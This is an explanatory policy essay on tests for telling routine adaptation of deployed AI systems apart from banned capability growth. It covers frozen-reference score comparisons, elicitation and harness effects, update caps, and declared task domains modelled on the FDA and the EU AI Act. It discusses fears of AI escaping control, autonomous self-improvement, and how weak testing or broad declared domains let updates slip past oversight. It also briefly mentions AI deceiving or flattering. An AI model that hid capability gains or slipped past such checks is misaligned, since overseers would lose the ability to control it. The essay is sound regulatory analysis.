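# Tests for separating routine adaptation from prohibited capability growth in deployed AI

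## What the tests have to separate, and why anyone needs them

An artificial intelligence (AI) system can keep changing after release. It may store notes about its users for later use or collect worked solutions to past problems, and its operator may retrain it on last week's conversations. Most of this is upkeep, like learning a new price list. But several groups want governments to stop AI systems from becoming more capable, for some years at least, because they expect a sufficiently capable system to escape human control. A system that learns from its work might become more capable without anyone deciding that it should. A rule that forbids capability growth but allows upkeep therefore needs a test to tell them apart.

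*Adaptation after deployment* is any lasting change in a released system's behavior that comes from its use. *Routine adaptation* is the part that a restriction would allow, such as learning a user's preferences or a firm's new product list. *Capability growth*, the part that a restriction would prohibit, is an increase in what the system can do when tested at its best. These definitions classify changes by purpose but don't provide a way to measure them, and a single update can be both routine adaptation and capability growth.

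### Where a released system keeps what it learns

Developers train today's language models by adjusting billions of numbers, called weights or parameters, and normally stop changing them at release. In *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues sort later changes into three levels by where the system stores them.

At the first level, the change is in the *context window*, the text the model uses to produce an answer. If a user asks for shorter replies, the replies get shorter until the session ends. At the second level, the system's weights stay the same, but it writes to an external store that survives the session. This store may be a chatbot's memory feature, a folder of reusable instructions for particular tasks, or a document collection that the system searches before it answers. Only the third level changes the system's own parameters, usually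 the weights, in response to use. A system with none of these mechanisms is "frozen".

Their notation makes the difference exact. Let z(s,t) be everything the system carries over after turn t of session s: earlier messages, stored notes and weights. Its answer to an input x is a draw from a probability distribution p(· | z(s,t), x). In a frozen system, z stays at its starting value z(0,0), so the same input gives every user the same distribution at any time. In a system that learns, z changes, and a release-day test result describes the system only at z(0,0). Two customers with the same product but different histories have, in this sense, different systems. Wilf-Townsend (2025), in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, points out a legal consequence, which is that there could be at least as many models to regulate as there are users.

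By the definition above, a change that vanishes with the session is not adaptation. The first level still matters, because a stored note takes effect only when the surrounding software copies it back into the context window. A rule that covers only weights would miss that route. It also matters whether a store or weight update serves one user or everyone. A shared update changes the system for all customers at once, while separate updates leave an inspector with thousands of variants, most of them untested.

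### A customer-service assistant

An invented example will make the tests easier to compare. A retailer of kitchen appliances runs a customer-service assistant on a general-purpose model licensed from a large developer. The model runs inside a *scaffold*, the software that gives a model its tools, memory and instructions. The retailer's scaffold connects the assistant to the order database and a refund tool, and supplies a page of house rules.

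The assistant learns in two ways. After a conversation it can write a short note ("error code 4 on the small dishwasher is nearly always a blocked filter"), and the scaffold searches these notes when the next customer arrives. Every Sunday night, an automatic job also trains an *adapter*, a small set of added weights, on the week's conversations that staff have marked as good. The main model's weights stay fixed during this training. The notes belong to the second level and the adapter to the third.

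Pacchiardi and colleagues consider only systems that adapt continuously and on their own, excluding one-off fine-tuning by users and new versions from providers. Their scope includes an automatic Sunday job that trains the adapter, but not the same training run by an engineer once a year and shipped as version 2. This distinction should matter little to someone worried about capability growth, since the weights change either way, though it may matter a good deal in deciding who is responsible.

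### What else can raise a score

Suppose the assistant resolves 60 out of 100 test complaints in January and 70 in April. The increase alone does not show capability growth, because it could have quite different causes.

Perhaps the assistant simply knows more, because its notes now hold the current product list. Pacchiardi and colleagues distinguish this kind of factual knowledge from capability. They also distinguish capability from what they call affordances, meaning the tools, permissions and connections that let a system act. If the retailer gave the assistant access to the courier's tracking page in March, the assistant would resolve more complaints even though its underlying model had not improved. These distinctions capture what most people mean by upkeep, but they are not sharp, since knowing enough facts about a subject begins to amount to competence in it.

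The assistant's *disposition* may also have changed, meaning what it tends to do rather than what it can do. (Pacchiardi and colleagues call this "propensity".) In January it handed every warranty dispute to a human, although it could have settled them, and by April it was settling them itself. Refusing, flattering and deceiving are also dispositions, and a change in one of them might be worse than any gain in skill. A test of the system's best performance may miss such a change.

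A note may also have caused the improvement. One line, such as "ask for the serial number before diagnosing", could raise the results on fault reports by several points. The January system would have scored higher too if a tester had put that line into its instructions on release day. Testers call this *elicitation*, the effort to get a system's best performance through prompts, tools or fine-tuning. On a strict reading of "at its best", the note has added nothing, because the system already had the ability. The reason for reading it this way is that anyone who wants to misuse a system will look for the helpful line, so the score with elicitation is the fair description of what a regulator approved. But testers can only find the best performance they can get in the time they have, which may fall short of the system's true best, so a rise between two tests may only mean that the second team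 worked harder.

A restriction is meant for the remaining case, in which the adapter has made the model better at, say, untangling a six-step dispute, in a way that no instruction could have drawn out of the January version. This kind of growth may not appear in the complaints score at all. Pacchiardi and colleagues imagine a coding system that helps a security researcher with legitimate work and becomes fluent in exploit techniques as a side effect. Wilf-Townsend asks what happens to an audit of a model's usefulness for building a bioweapon if a pharmaceutical company or university lab then uses the model in ways that slowly add to its capacities. Both cases are hypothetical. Neither requires anyone to intend harm, so a rule based only on an update's purpose would allow them.

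### What the proposals would restrict

The proposals that create the need for a test differ considerably in what they forbid and in how relevant they are to a system like the retailer's.

*A Narrow Path* is a three-phase plan whose first phase is meant to keep anyone from developing superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, for 20 years. One of its conditions is that no AIs improve other AIs. Another limits the general intelligence of AI systems so that they cannot reach a superhuman level at general tasks. When a reader objected that the first condition was too onerous, its defenders explained that it applies only to "found systems", those produced by mathematical optimisation rather than written by a programmer. That definition certainly covers the assistant, and another reader replied that it covers ChatGPT and nearly every other useful AI system.

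The assistant could count as an AI that improves an AI, because its notes improve its own later work and its adapter trains on conversations it helped produce. A retailer could answer that the staff who mark the good conversations are doing the improving. The plan's summary doesn't settle the matter, because it has no clause on ordinary updates. In a policy brief, ControlAI, the campaign group behind the plan, asks for a British regulator that would prohibit "autonomous self-improvement" and license frontier developers so that models are safe "before, during, and after development". Since that includes safety after development, the regulator would have an interest in released systems. The word "autonomous" may be meant to exempt cases like the retailer's, but a job that runs every Sunday without a human decision is autonomous in the ordinary sense.

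The most detailed text is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It drafts a treaty, centred on the United States and China, that would halt the advance of dangerous capabilities while preserving access to current, safe applications. To do both, states would have to distinguish upkeep from growth. The treaty would rely mainly on a limit on training computation, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), and a ban on research that would make the limit ineffective.

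Unlike *A Narrow Path*, this draft gives an answer for ordinary updates, though it never discusses them under that name. Its definition of a training run covers any process that optimises an AI's parameters and explicitly lists fine-tuning, so the Sunday adapter counts as a training run. But countries may allow runs below a set amount of computation without oversight or approval, and a retailer's adapter would almost certainly fall far below that limit. The notes change no parameters, and the draft excludes such methods, giving prompting as an example. It therefore permits both of the assistant's ways of learning by default, whatever either does to the assistant's abilities.

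Scher and colleagues would rather limit training by the capabilities of the trained system, but they use computation instead because nobody can confidently predict, before training a new AI, what it will be able to do. That reason has less force here, since the retailer could test each new adapter on Monday morning before customers use it. The obstacle is expense. Pacchiardi and colleagues consider testing after every step of adaptation ideal, but infeasible once systems adapt often and separately for each user. The retailer has only one shared adapter to test each week, which is about the easiest case. Scher and colleagues also concede that an innovation which made much better use of fine-tuning, or of computation at the time of use, would pose a major risk to the agreement. If learning on the job became that innovation, the exemption for small runs would leave that risk unchecked.

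The issue also arises in *The Closing Window* (2026), which examines a regime based on the MIRI draft. Under that regime, people could keep running existing systems, since these are not catastrophically dangerous. If catastrophically dangerous systems came to exist, running them would require monitoring, and one option is to verify that chips run only approved models. Such approval assumes that a model doesn't change after it is approved. If inspectors compared only weights, the assistant would pass however much its notes had changed its behaviour, and it would fail every Monday even if its adapter had learned only two new product names.

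Two American bills from 2026 take different approaches. One of them, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would forbid anyone to develop or deploy artificial superintelligence, and would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has clear rules and a process for reviewing models. Its broad definition covers a system that matches human performance across a broad range of tasks, and also one that "can easily be modified" to do so. A system's legal status on release day therefore depends partly on what later updates could make of it. This gives regulators a reason to care about adaptation, but no measure of how much adaptation is too much.

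The bill's penalties would run to 20 years in prison for individuals and a "corporate death penalty" for companies, so a retailer would want to know whether its Sunday job counts as advanced AI development. The sponsors' one-page summary contains nothing on ordinary updates to deployed systems. According to the summary, the agency would have to monitor frontier systems for dangerous capabilities throughout their lifecycle, and any test for updates would presumably become part of that work.

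The other bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would not ban anything. According to the office of Rep. George Whitesides, who introduced it with Rep. Pat Harrigan, it would direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing body, to track how far AI systems carry out AI research on their own. Federal evaluators could ask developers for internal figures, including estimates of how much work is done without human review. The bill is aimed at laboratories where AI systems help build the next model. The sponsors' announcement does not mention released products that learn from their customers, and the evaluations it describes take place before deployment, so the bill would change very little for the assistant. It is relevant because it treats self-improvement as something to measure before anyone decides what to forbid.

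None of these documents contains a test that classifies an update to a deployed system by its effects. The same gap exists outside proposals for a halt. Wilf-Townsend observes that provisions of the European Union's AI Act and of California's SB 53, a state law on frontier AI, select models for regulation by the amount of computation used to train them, and that this proxy becomes less reliable if models gain abilities in use. He asks whether it will be possible to permit certain kinds of changes and not others, and thinks the answer may depend on technology that does not yet exist. He also allows that continual learning may never arrive in a strong form, or may turn out to be benign. A crude test would then be enough, since finer tests are worth the effort only if adaptation can add abilities that matter.

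### Five candidate tests

Four questions apply to every candidate. Does it track what people fear, or only something that usually accompanies it? Can anyone measure it with existing tools? How much testing does it require, and how many useful updates would it block? Does it detect *accumulation*, where many updates, each small enough to pass, add up to a large change? The assistant gets 52 adapters a year, so a candidate that does well on the first three questions but misses accumulation would not be enough.

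The table lists the five tests and, for each, the question that at first looks hardest for it. Some critics would reject all five because they think no test of results is adequate.

| Test | An update passes if | Hardest question at first sight |
|---|---|---|
| Measured gain over a frozen reference | the adapted system scores no more than a set margin above a stored, unchanged copy of the approved system | Cost: who runs the full set of tests every Monday? |
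| Declared task domain | the assistant keeps to the tasks, users and tools in its approval, such as orders, refunds and faults | Tracking the fear: can a system grow dangerous while it keeps to its job? |
| Generality of gains | better handling of refunds brings no improvement on tasks outside the training, such as programming | Measurement: which of the countless other tasks should a tester try? |
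| Update caps | the inputs to learning, such as training computation or memory size, stay under a limit | Accumulation: do 52 small updates stay small together? |
| Reversibility | the operator can restore an earlier state of the adapter and the notes, and the change disappears | Tracking the fear: what if the harm comes before the rollback? |

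## Measuring the gain against a frozen reference

The most direct way to enforce a ban on capability growth is to measure what a system can do before and after it learns from its work. The operator stores a complete copy of the system, called the *frozen reference*, on the day of approval and gives every later version the same tests as that copy.

Supporters of this test have a strong case because it measures abilities directly, whereas caps on computation or memory limit what goes into learning in the hope that abilities will not grow. The result is the same whether the retailer's assistant improved through its notes, its Sunday adapter or a method nobody has invented yet, so an operator gains nothing by moving the learning out of the weights and into a text file. The test also allows routine upkeep. An adapter that has absorbed four hundred new product names will pass, however large the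 update, if the assistant has become no better at anything the regulator has listed.

Comparing two versions is also easier than judging one. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a guide to the statistics of language-model testing, writes that a model's score usually has no inherent meaning and makes sense mainly when compared with other models' scores. If the answer key is wrong on a question, both versions lose the point, and subtracting one score from the other removes much of the error.

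### The rule, and who has to prove what

The *capability delta* is the adapted system's score minus the frozen reference's score on the same tests under the same conditions. For a capability c, such as finding flaws in software, Δ(c) = A(c) − R(c), where A is the adapted system's score and R is the reference's. The regulator publishes a list of capabilities with a margin m(c) for each, and prohibits an update if Δ(c) exceeds m(c) for any of them. Pacchiardi and colleagues warn of "unbalanced specialisation", where a system becomes proficient in one domain at the expense of others. If the regulator averaged the deltas instead, the losses would hide the gain.

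A test can only estimate the true delta, because it has a limited number of questions and a language model, which chooses its words partly at random, will answer some of them differently on a second try. Miller therefore treats the questions as a sample from an infinite unseen pool and estimates how well the model would do on the whole pool. The estimate comes with a confidence interval, and the regulator has to decide what to do with it.

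Blocking an update only when the test finds a statistically significant gain is a bad rule for a regulator, though the same standard suits a researcher who has to show that her new model is better. In an invented example of Miller's, two models called Galleon and Dreadnought take a coding test of 164 questions. Dreadnought leads by 3.1 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.0 point behind to 7.2 points ahead, so the difference is not statistically significant. If Galleon were the approved system and Dreadnought its update, the update would pass, even though the data are compatible with a gain of seven points. An operator could even improve its chance of passing by using fewer questions, because a shorter test is less likely to detect a gain.

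Medical statisticians have long had a remedy for this problem. A trial that finds no difference between a new drug and an established one does little to prove that the new drug is no worse, since the trial may have been too small to detect a difference. A *non-inferiority test* therefore assumes that the new drug is worse by at least some margin, and the manufacturer must produce data strong enough to reject that assumption. An *equivalence test* also requires the data to reject the assumption that the new drug is better by at least some margin.

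For capability growth, the regulator would assume that the gain is at least as large as the margin until the operator shows otherwise. An update passes only if the upper end of the confidence interval for the delta lies below m(c), so imprecise testing now counts against the operator. Dreadnought would fail with any margin up to seven points, and its operator could respond by running a larger test.

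The changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the AI company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, records a similar shift in the burden of proof. In October 2024 the company stopped relying on evaluations specified in advance and began requiring an affirmative case that its models were far enough from certain capability thresholds. Such a case gets harder to make as models improve. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) wrote on its policy updates page that confidently ruling out its threshold for automated AI research was becoming increasingly difficult and required more subjective assessments than it would like.

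Choosing the margin is harder than doing the statistics. The margin can't be zero, because no finite test could prove that an unchanged system's gain is below zero. Ideally it would depend on how far the approved system is from being dangerous, so that a weak system could gain more than a strong one. But an early version of Anthropic's policy called for a sixfold buffer between tested models and its thresholds, and Anthropic later admitted that it could not confidently predict such a buffer with its techniques. A regulator would probably have to set the margin using some evidence and a good deal of convention, as with speed limits.

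### What happens on Monday morning

The retailer's copy from approval day must include the weights, the notes as they stood, the house rules, the tools, the scaffold that connects them, and settings such as how much randomness the model uses in choosing words. The retailer must store the system as well as its scores, because it will have to test the old version on new questions. Since the main model is licensed, its developer would have to keep that version running for as long as the approval lasts, perhaps years longer than it otherwise would.

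The tester then picks questions that neither version has seen. The adapter trains on last week's conversations, and if a test question has leaked into them or into the notes, the assistant may score higher only because it has memorized the answer. The questions should also test the abilities that the regulator fears, which are unlikely to come up in complaints about dishwashers.

Testers should put equal effort into eliciting the capabilities of both versions, but they need not use identical prompts. A prompt refined over three weeks for the January assistant may work badly on the April one. Each version should get its own best prompt, from testers with the same hours, tools and computing resources. Even a leading laboratory can get elicitation wrong. Anthropic reported in 2024 that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques such as best-of-N, where the model makes several attempts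 and the tester keeps the best, and chain-of-thought prompting, where the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. The company thought the risk of a substantial underestimate was low.

If testers fail to elicit the reference's full capability, the measured gain will be too large and may block a harmless update. If they fail to elicit the new version's full capability, prohibited growth can go undetected, and an operator who wants approval has a motive to let that happen. One safeguard is to have a single team test both versions without knowing which is which.

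The assistant's notes complicate this comparison. If the tester copies April's notes into the January system, the delta excludes whatever the notes added. If the tester leaves them out, even one helpful line that anyone could have written on release day counts as growth. A reasonable solution is to apply equal effort and let the testers write the January system any notes they can think of in the time allowed. They would soon think of "ask for the serial number before diagnosing", but they would not reproduce three thousand worked repairs, so any advantage from those repairs would count as growth. A further run with January's weights and April's notes would show how much of the delta came from the notes and how much from the adapter.

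After both versions have answered, the tester compares them question by question. For each question i, the tester takes the difference d(i) = a(i) − r(i) between the two scores, then averages the differences and computes the standard error from their spread:

SE = √( Var(d) / n )

The paired method compares the two versions question by question, so a question that both get right or both get wrong gives a difference of zero. Miller recommends it whenever two models answer the same questions. Pairing gives a more precise estimate, a gain Miller calls "free", because even unrelated models tend to agree on which questions are hard. Two versions of one assistant should agree far more, because they share nearly all their weights.

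### How many questions it takes

Suppose that the January assistant gets 70% of the questions right and the tester wants to notice a gain of 2 points. By convention the test should raise a false alarm in at most 5% of cases where nothing has changed (the 5% level) and find a real 2-point gain in 80% of cases (80% power). The number of questions is then

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V / δ²

where δ is the gain, here 0.02, and V is the variance of the difference between the versions on a single question. The two constants come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%.

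If each version answers a separate set of questions, each contributes a variance of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. V is then 0.42, and each version needs about 8,200 questions. If both versions instead answer the same questions, their results might differ on 10% of them, with only the April version right on 6% and only the January version right on 4%. In that case V falls to about 0.10, and about 1,950 questions are enough.

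The same formula gives the amount of testing needed to show that a gain is below the margin. In that case, δ is the distance between the true gain and the margin, and the 80% is the chance that an acceptable update passes.

| What the tester wants to establish | Design | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| There is a gain, when the true gain is 2 points | separate questions | about 8,200 per version |
| There is a gain, when the true gain is 2 points | same questions, results differ on 10% | about 1,950 |
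| The gain is below 2 points, when the true gain is 0 | same questions, results differ on 10% | about 1,950 |
| The gain is below 2 points, when the true gain is 1 point | same questions, results differ on 10% | about 7,800 |
| The gain is below 2 points, when the true gain is 1.5 points | same questions, results differ on 10% | about 31,000 |

Clearing an update takes fairly little testing if it adds no capability, but is nearly impossible if it uses most of its allowance. Operators would in effect have to stay well inside the official margin. For comparison, Miller suggests that new evaluations should contain at least 1,000 questions, based on a worked example with a 3-point difference.

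The 10% is an assumption and may be optimistic. Miller works through a case in which difficulty is spread evenly, from questions the model never gets right to questions it always does. In that case, if the same model answered every question twice, it would get a third of them right one time and wrong the other. The retailer would then need about 6,500 questions to clear an adapter that had changed nothing. It can reduce that number by asking each version each question several times and averaging the scores. With ten tries per question, 650 questions would be enough. The total number of answers is the same, but experts have to write the questions, which usually cost more than answers.

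Miller advises testers not to remove the randomness by turning down the model's "temperature", the setting that controls it. Doing so changes the behavior of the system under test and can make the noise worse. On a true/false test with evenly spread difficulty, a temperature of zero triples the smallest variance that a tester could otherwise reach.

Testers can also go wrong by treating related questions as independent. Twenty questions about one dishwasher provide less information than twenty independent questions. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was about three times the one calculated by assuming independence. A tester needs about nine times as much data to make up for that difference.

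A longer list of capabilities also makes a harmless update more likely to fail at least one test. If the regulator lists twenty capabilities and each test has 80% power, an update that adds no capability has only about a 1% chance of passing all twenty, assuming the results are independent (0.8 to the power of 20 is 0.012). To raise that chance to 95%, each test would need about 5,700 questions instead of 1,950. Even then, two or three of the retailer's harmless adapters would fail by chance each year. The retailer would ask to repeat failed tests, but unlimited repeats would eventually let a harmful adapter through, so the rule would have to limit them.

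### Tests with no room left at the top

The calculation assumed a score of 70%, which leaves room for improvement. The strongest models score close to 100% on several well-known benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch announcement for the company's current flagship model, reports scores of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath (mathematics), 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 (puzzle games) and 100% on ExploitBench (security). The company describes these results as the limit of what the tests can measure. If Astra were a frozen reference, no later version could beat it by more than 2 percentage points on any of these tests, whatever it had learned.

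Even below the ceiling, the significance of a one-point gain depends on the reference score. A rise from 70% to 72% removes one error in fifteen, while a rise from 97% to 99% removes two in three. A fixed margin in percentage points therefore becomes more lenient as the reference gets stronger, whereas a cautious regulator would want it to become stricter.

A regulator can often keep using an old test by measuring something other than success. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, and its organisers also count the moves a player needs. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra in a configuration that scored 98.6% used fewer moves than the median successful human on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. A later version could still improve by using even fewer. When no such measure is available, someone has to write harder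 tests. The stored copy can take a new test years after its approval, but the supply of hard tests has to keep up with the models.

### Capabilities nobody listed

Deltas are measured only for the capabilities on the list. If an adapter makes the retailer's assistant better at something that no one thought to test, the update passes. A longer list helps, but each entry requires several thousand questions. Adding a few tests of general reasoning can also help detect unlisted gains, on the theory that an ability rarely improves sharply without others improving too. How well these tests work depends on how far gains spread from one task to another.

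A fixed list of capabilities would also become outdated. According to its changelog, Anthropic stopped specifying evaluations in advance partly because such tests may miss emerging risks, and partly because its most accurate tests changed too often for its board to approve them beforehand. Both reasons would apply to a regulator writing a list into law. With a frozen reference, the regulator can at least add a capability later and test both the old and current systems on it in the same week, which may show that an update already in use should not have passed.

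Pacchiardi and colleagues want testers to stop relying on snapshots and instead put a learning system through many simulated histories before release, to map which combinations of abilities and tendencies it can reach and how likely each one is. After release, monitors would forecast how a particular copy will develop. They concede that forecasting may face fundamental obstacles like those in the study of dynamical systems, where small differences can grow until prediction fails. But a regulator could benefit from the simulations even without accurate forecasts. If a coding assistant drifted toward writing exploits in one simulated history out of fifty, that would be reason enough to put exploit-writing on the list.

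### Better elicitation, discovered later

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) describes running the model GPT-5.6 Sol with different software around it. One setting kept the model's reasoning from one request to the next, and the other turned on compaction, which condenses a long conversation so that the model can continue. With both settings on, Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the official leaderboard had solved any level beyond the first.

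If a regulator had approved Sol in June because of its low score and then tested an adapted version in August with both settings on, the delta would have been enormous even though none of it came from learning. Rerunning the reference with the new settings raises its score too, so the delta shrinks to what the adaptation added.

Even if the delta is now close to zero, anyone with access to the approved system can do far more with it than the regulator believed at approval. Comparing two versions does not detect a discovery that makes both more capable by a similar amount. The regulator would therefore also need an absolute limit, and would have to reopen the approval if the reference itself exceeded it. Anthropic's thresholds are absolute in that they describe, for example, a system that could significantly help people with basic technical training make certain weapons, regardless of how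 capable its predecessor was. A proposal that objects to dangerous systems needs such a limit, but a system could become much more capable without crossing it, so a proposal that objects to growth itself needs the delta.

A new technique might also help only the adapted version. For example, an adapter might have taught the assistant to keep better working notes, with no visible benefit until somebody gave it space to write them. The original test would have missed this growth because of poor elicitation of the new version. A pass is therefore provisional, and a regulator would have reason to retest old updates whenever a major technique appears.

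### One model, two scaffolds

ARC Prize, the foundation behind ARC-AGI-3, published scores of 62.7% and 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra on the same day in September 2026. It had run the model in two *harnesses*, the testers' word for scaffolds used in evaluations. In the Standard harness, a minimal interface that is the same for every company's models, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote. The Provider Adapter harness (not an adapter in the sense of added weights) used features that OpenAI had designed for the model. It preserved Astra's hidden reasoning between requests and compacted long conversations, much like the settings that had helped Sol.

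ARC Prize also varied the reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model thinks before it acts:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Astra scored 34 points higher in the Provider Adapter harness with no reasoning effort than in the Standard harness at maximum effort. The gap between the two headline scores is more than eighteen times the 2-point margin, even though the model learned nothing between the tests. A regulator who tested the reference in one harness and the update in the other would mostly be measuring the difference between the harnesses.

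People do sometimes compare scores from different harnesses. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that a widely repeated comparison set Astra's 99.9% against 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, although Sol's figure came from the Standard harness. The Next Web had printed the comparison itself.

A regulator should at least require the same harness for both versions, but it must also decide which harness to use. ARC Prize plans to keep reporting both a Standard score, which compares models under identical conditions, and a score that shows how well a model does with the features built for it. Only the second score comes close to measuring the most a system can do. For a ban on capability growth, the better procedure is to run both versions in every harness on an agreed list and subtract the reference's best score from the new version's best score. If an update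 raised Astra from 62.7% to 80% in the Standard harness, the increase would not count as growth on this test, because the reference could already reach 99.9% in the other harness. That is the right result if the concern is misuse by someone who will find the better harness.

A new scaffold never counts as growth in this comparison, because the reference gets it too. If the retailer replaced its assistant's scaffold and the assistant became twice as able, the delta would stay at zero. The regulator would have to treat a change of scaffold as a separate reason to re-examine the whole system.

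### When to test again

Weekly testing would be expensive. ARC Prize spent $18,817 on the run that produced the 99.9%, and its other runs of Astra cost between about $17,000 and $50,000. At the price of the best run, testing 52 new versions a year on this one benchmark would cost nearly $1 million, not counting repeated answers or retests of the reference. An assistant for kitchen appliances would cost less to run, but testers would still need a rule for deciding which updates need the full procedure.

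Under the version of its policy that took effect in July 2026, for example, Anthropic commits to a Risk Report every three to six months covering all its publicly deployed models. Between reports, it publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model that it judges "significantly more capable" than every model whose relevant risks it has already analysed in public. For models in internal use, it publishes the analysis within 30 days of determining that the risks from misalignment or automated research significantly exceed those of all the models already analysed.

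Earlier versions relied more on numbers. From October 2024 the policy called for a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in *effective compute* or six months of accumulated improvements made after the main training. Effective compute is the amount of computation multiplied by the efficiency of the methods, so tripling both gives a ninefold increase. The retailer's adapters would probably never have reached the fourfold threshold, since each takes a tiny fraction of the computation used to train the main model, but the six-month clause would have applied to them.

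The current trigger is nearly circular when applied to a ban on growth, because an operator must know that an update made the system significantly more capable before deciding whether to measure the gain. Anthropic's staff can use everything they know about a new model to make that judgment, but a retailer whose system is updated by an automatic Sunday job has no comparable knowledge. The trigger also compares each model with the most capable one analysed so far rather than with a fixed copy, so the standard rises over time.

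Testing on a fixed schedule avoids the circularity, though Anthropic's experience suggests that the tests should not be too close together. Anthropic used to assess its models every three months, and found that this led its teams to run frequent evaluations at the expense of thorough ones. It once finished three days late because the testers were still improving their elicitation. A retailer will not manage every week what a frontier developer struggled to do well every quarter. More plausibly, the retailer would run a short automatic comparison with the frozen reference every Monday. It would run the full test twice a year, after any change of scaffold, and whenever the short comparison could not rule out a large gain. A short comparison of 200 questions, with results differing on 10% of them, has a margin of error of about 4.4 percentage points either way, so it would detect a large, sudden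 gain but miss a gradual one.

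## Keeping adaptation inside a declared task domain

An operator that cannot run a full test every week might prefer to agree with the regulator beforehand on what its system may learn. Under a declared task domain, an update would pass as long as the system kept to the tasks, users and tools named in its approval.

With a declared domain, the operator lists what it wants the system to learn, and anything else needs a new application. This avoids a weakness of measuring gains against a frozen reference, which lets an update through if the ability it adds is missing from the regulator's list. The regulator also sees the plan before training, and reading a plan takes far less work than writing two thousand test questions. There is precedent for this approach, since American regulators already approve medical devices that change after sale, and the European Union has put a similar rule into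 its AI Act.

### Change plans for medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medical devices before they go on sale. Manufacturers would normally need a separate authorisation for each significant change, according to *AI-Enabled Device Software Functions*, a guide by the law firm Foley & Lardner. This is a heavy burden for manufacturers that retrain their software every few months. The FDA therefore lets them submit a *predetermined change control plan* with their original application. After the FDA has reviewed the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes described in it without applying again.

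In the current guidance, the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the agency recommends a plan with three parts:

1. a description of the planned modifications;
2. the methods for developing, validating and introducing them;
3. an assessment of their impact.

*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the Brussels think tank CERRE, describes a hypothetical case that fits this scheme well, although it concerns European law. A hospital uses a program that estimates a surgical patient's risk of death or major complications within 30 days. The program's maker wants to recalibrate it on a larger, more recent group of patients, which would make it more accurate for the elderly.

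In an American application, the first part of the plan would describe the recalibration and the source of the new records. The second would specify which records are held back for testing each new version, the accuracy required in every age group, and the steps for introducing the update. The third would weigh better predictions for older patients against the risk of worse predictions for younger patients. An update that followed the plan and passed its tests could go straight to hospitals.

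The retailer could write a similar document. Every Sunday, the adapter would learn new products, common faults and the staff's preferred wording, and the retailer would use held-back complaints to check that the new version still worked. The impact assessment would be much harder to write. The hospital program produces only a risk score, so its maker can consider most of the ways a retrained version might go wrong. Because the assistant produces text, which could be advice about a dishwasher or a working computer program, a full assessment would have to cover every other skill it might pick up from a week of complaints.

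Even the hospital's plan doesn't cover effects on other software that uses the risk score. In CERRE's case, a second program on the ward uses the score to set its alarms, with looser limits for low-risk patients. After the recalibration, the same score means something slightly different, so the alarms may work less well even though nobody has changed the ward program. CERRE expects that the update, judged on its own, would still count as routine. The retailer would have the same problem if, for instance, other software ordered spare parts based on the assistant's diagnoses.

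### Intended purpose in the EU AI Act

EU law on AI is based on a system's *intended purpose*, which Article 3(12) of the AI Act defines as the use that the provider intends, including its context and conditions, as described in the provider's instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. Before selling a system for a high-risk use such as recruitment, the provider must complete a *conformity assessment* showing that the system meets requirements such as risk management, human oversight and accuracy.

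A change after sale is a *substantial modification* under Article 3(23) if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial assessment and it either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the intended purpose. The system then counts as new and needs another assessment. A customer who makes such a change takes on the provider's duties.

Under Article 43(4), a change to a high-risk system that continues to learn, or to its performance, isn't a substantial modification if the provider determined the change at the initial assessment and recorded it in the technical documentation. CERRE adds that the changes must stay within the limits of the original risk assessment. Like the FDA's plan, the exemption depends on what the developer documented before the learning began.

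The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus but left these three provisions unchanged, according to *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the text by the law firm Osborne Clarke. The amendments delayed the high-risk duties. For recruitment and the other uses listed in Annex III, they start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Europe therefore has no experience yet of enforcing its rule for learning systems.

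CERRE tries the rule out on a tool that ranks applicants for entry-level jobs in a shop:

| Change to the tool | Is it a substantial modification? |
|---|---|
| It also assesses current employees for promotion, using attendance and performance data, and analyses applicants' videos | Probably, unless the first assessment anticipated these changes |
| It ranks applicants for every job in the company | Unclear: the use is the same, but it affects more people |
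| The company retrains it on the last twelve months of applications | Unclear: this looks like maintenance, but accuracy may shift between demographic groups |
| The company changes the scoring weights and lowers the cut-off | Unclear: the code and training data stay the same, but the risks may not |
| The vendor replaces the underlying general-purpose model with a newer one | It depends on what the first assessment anticipated |

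The last row matters most for a ban on capability growth. A new underlying model could be far more capable than the old one, even though the tool's task, ranking job applicants, stayed the same. If the vendor had written "we will update the underlying model from time to time" into its first assessment, it could argue that the change was planned. CERRE observes that providers can choose strategically how broadly to define that assessment. They have an incentive to define it broadly because doing so saves them work later.

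A rule against capability growth would need a regulator to review declared domains and refuse those that are too broad, since an operator that both writes and approves its own domain can make it as broad as it likes. The FDA reviews a manufacturer's plan itself, but the AI Act relies on the provider's internal assessment for most of the uses in Annex III.

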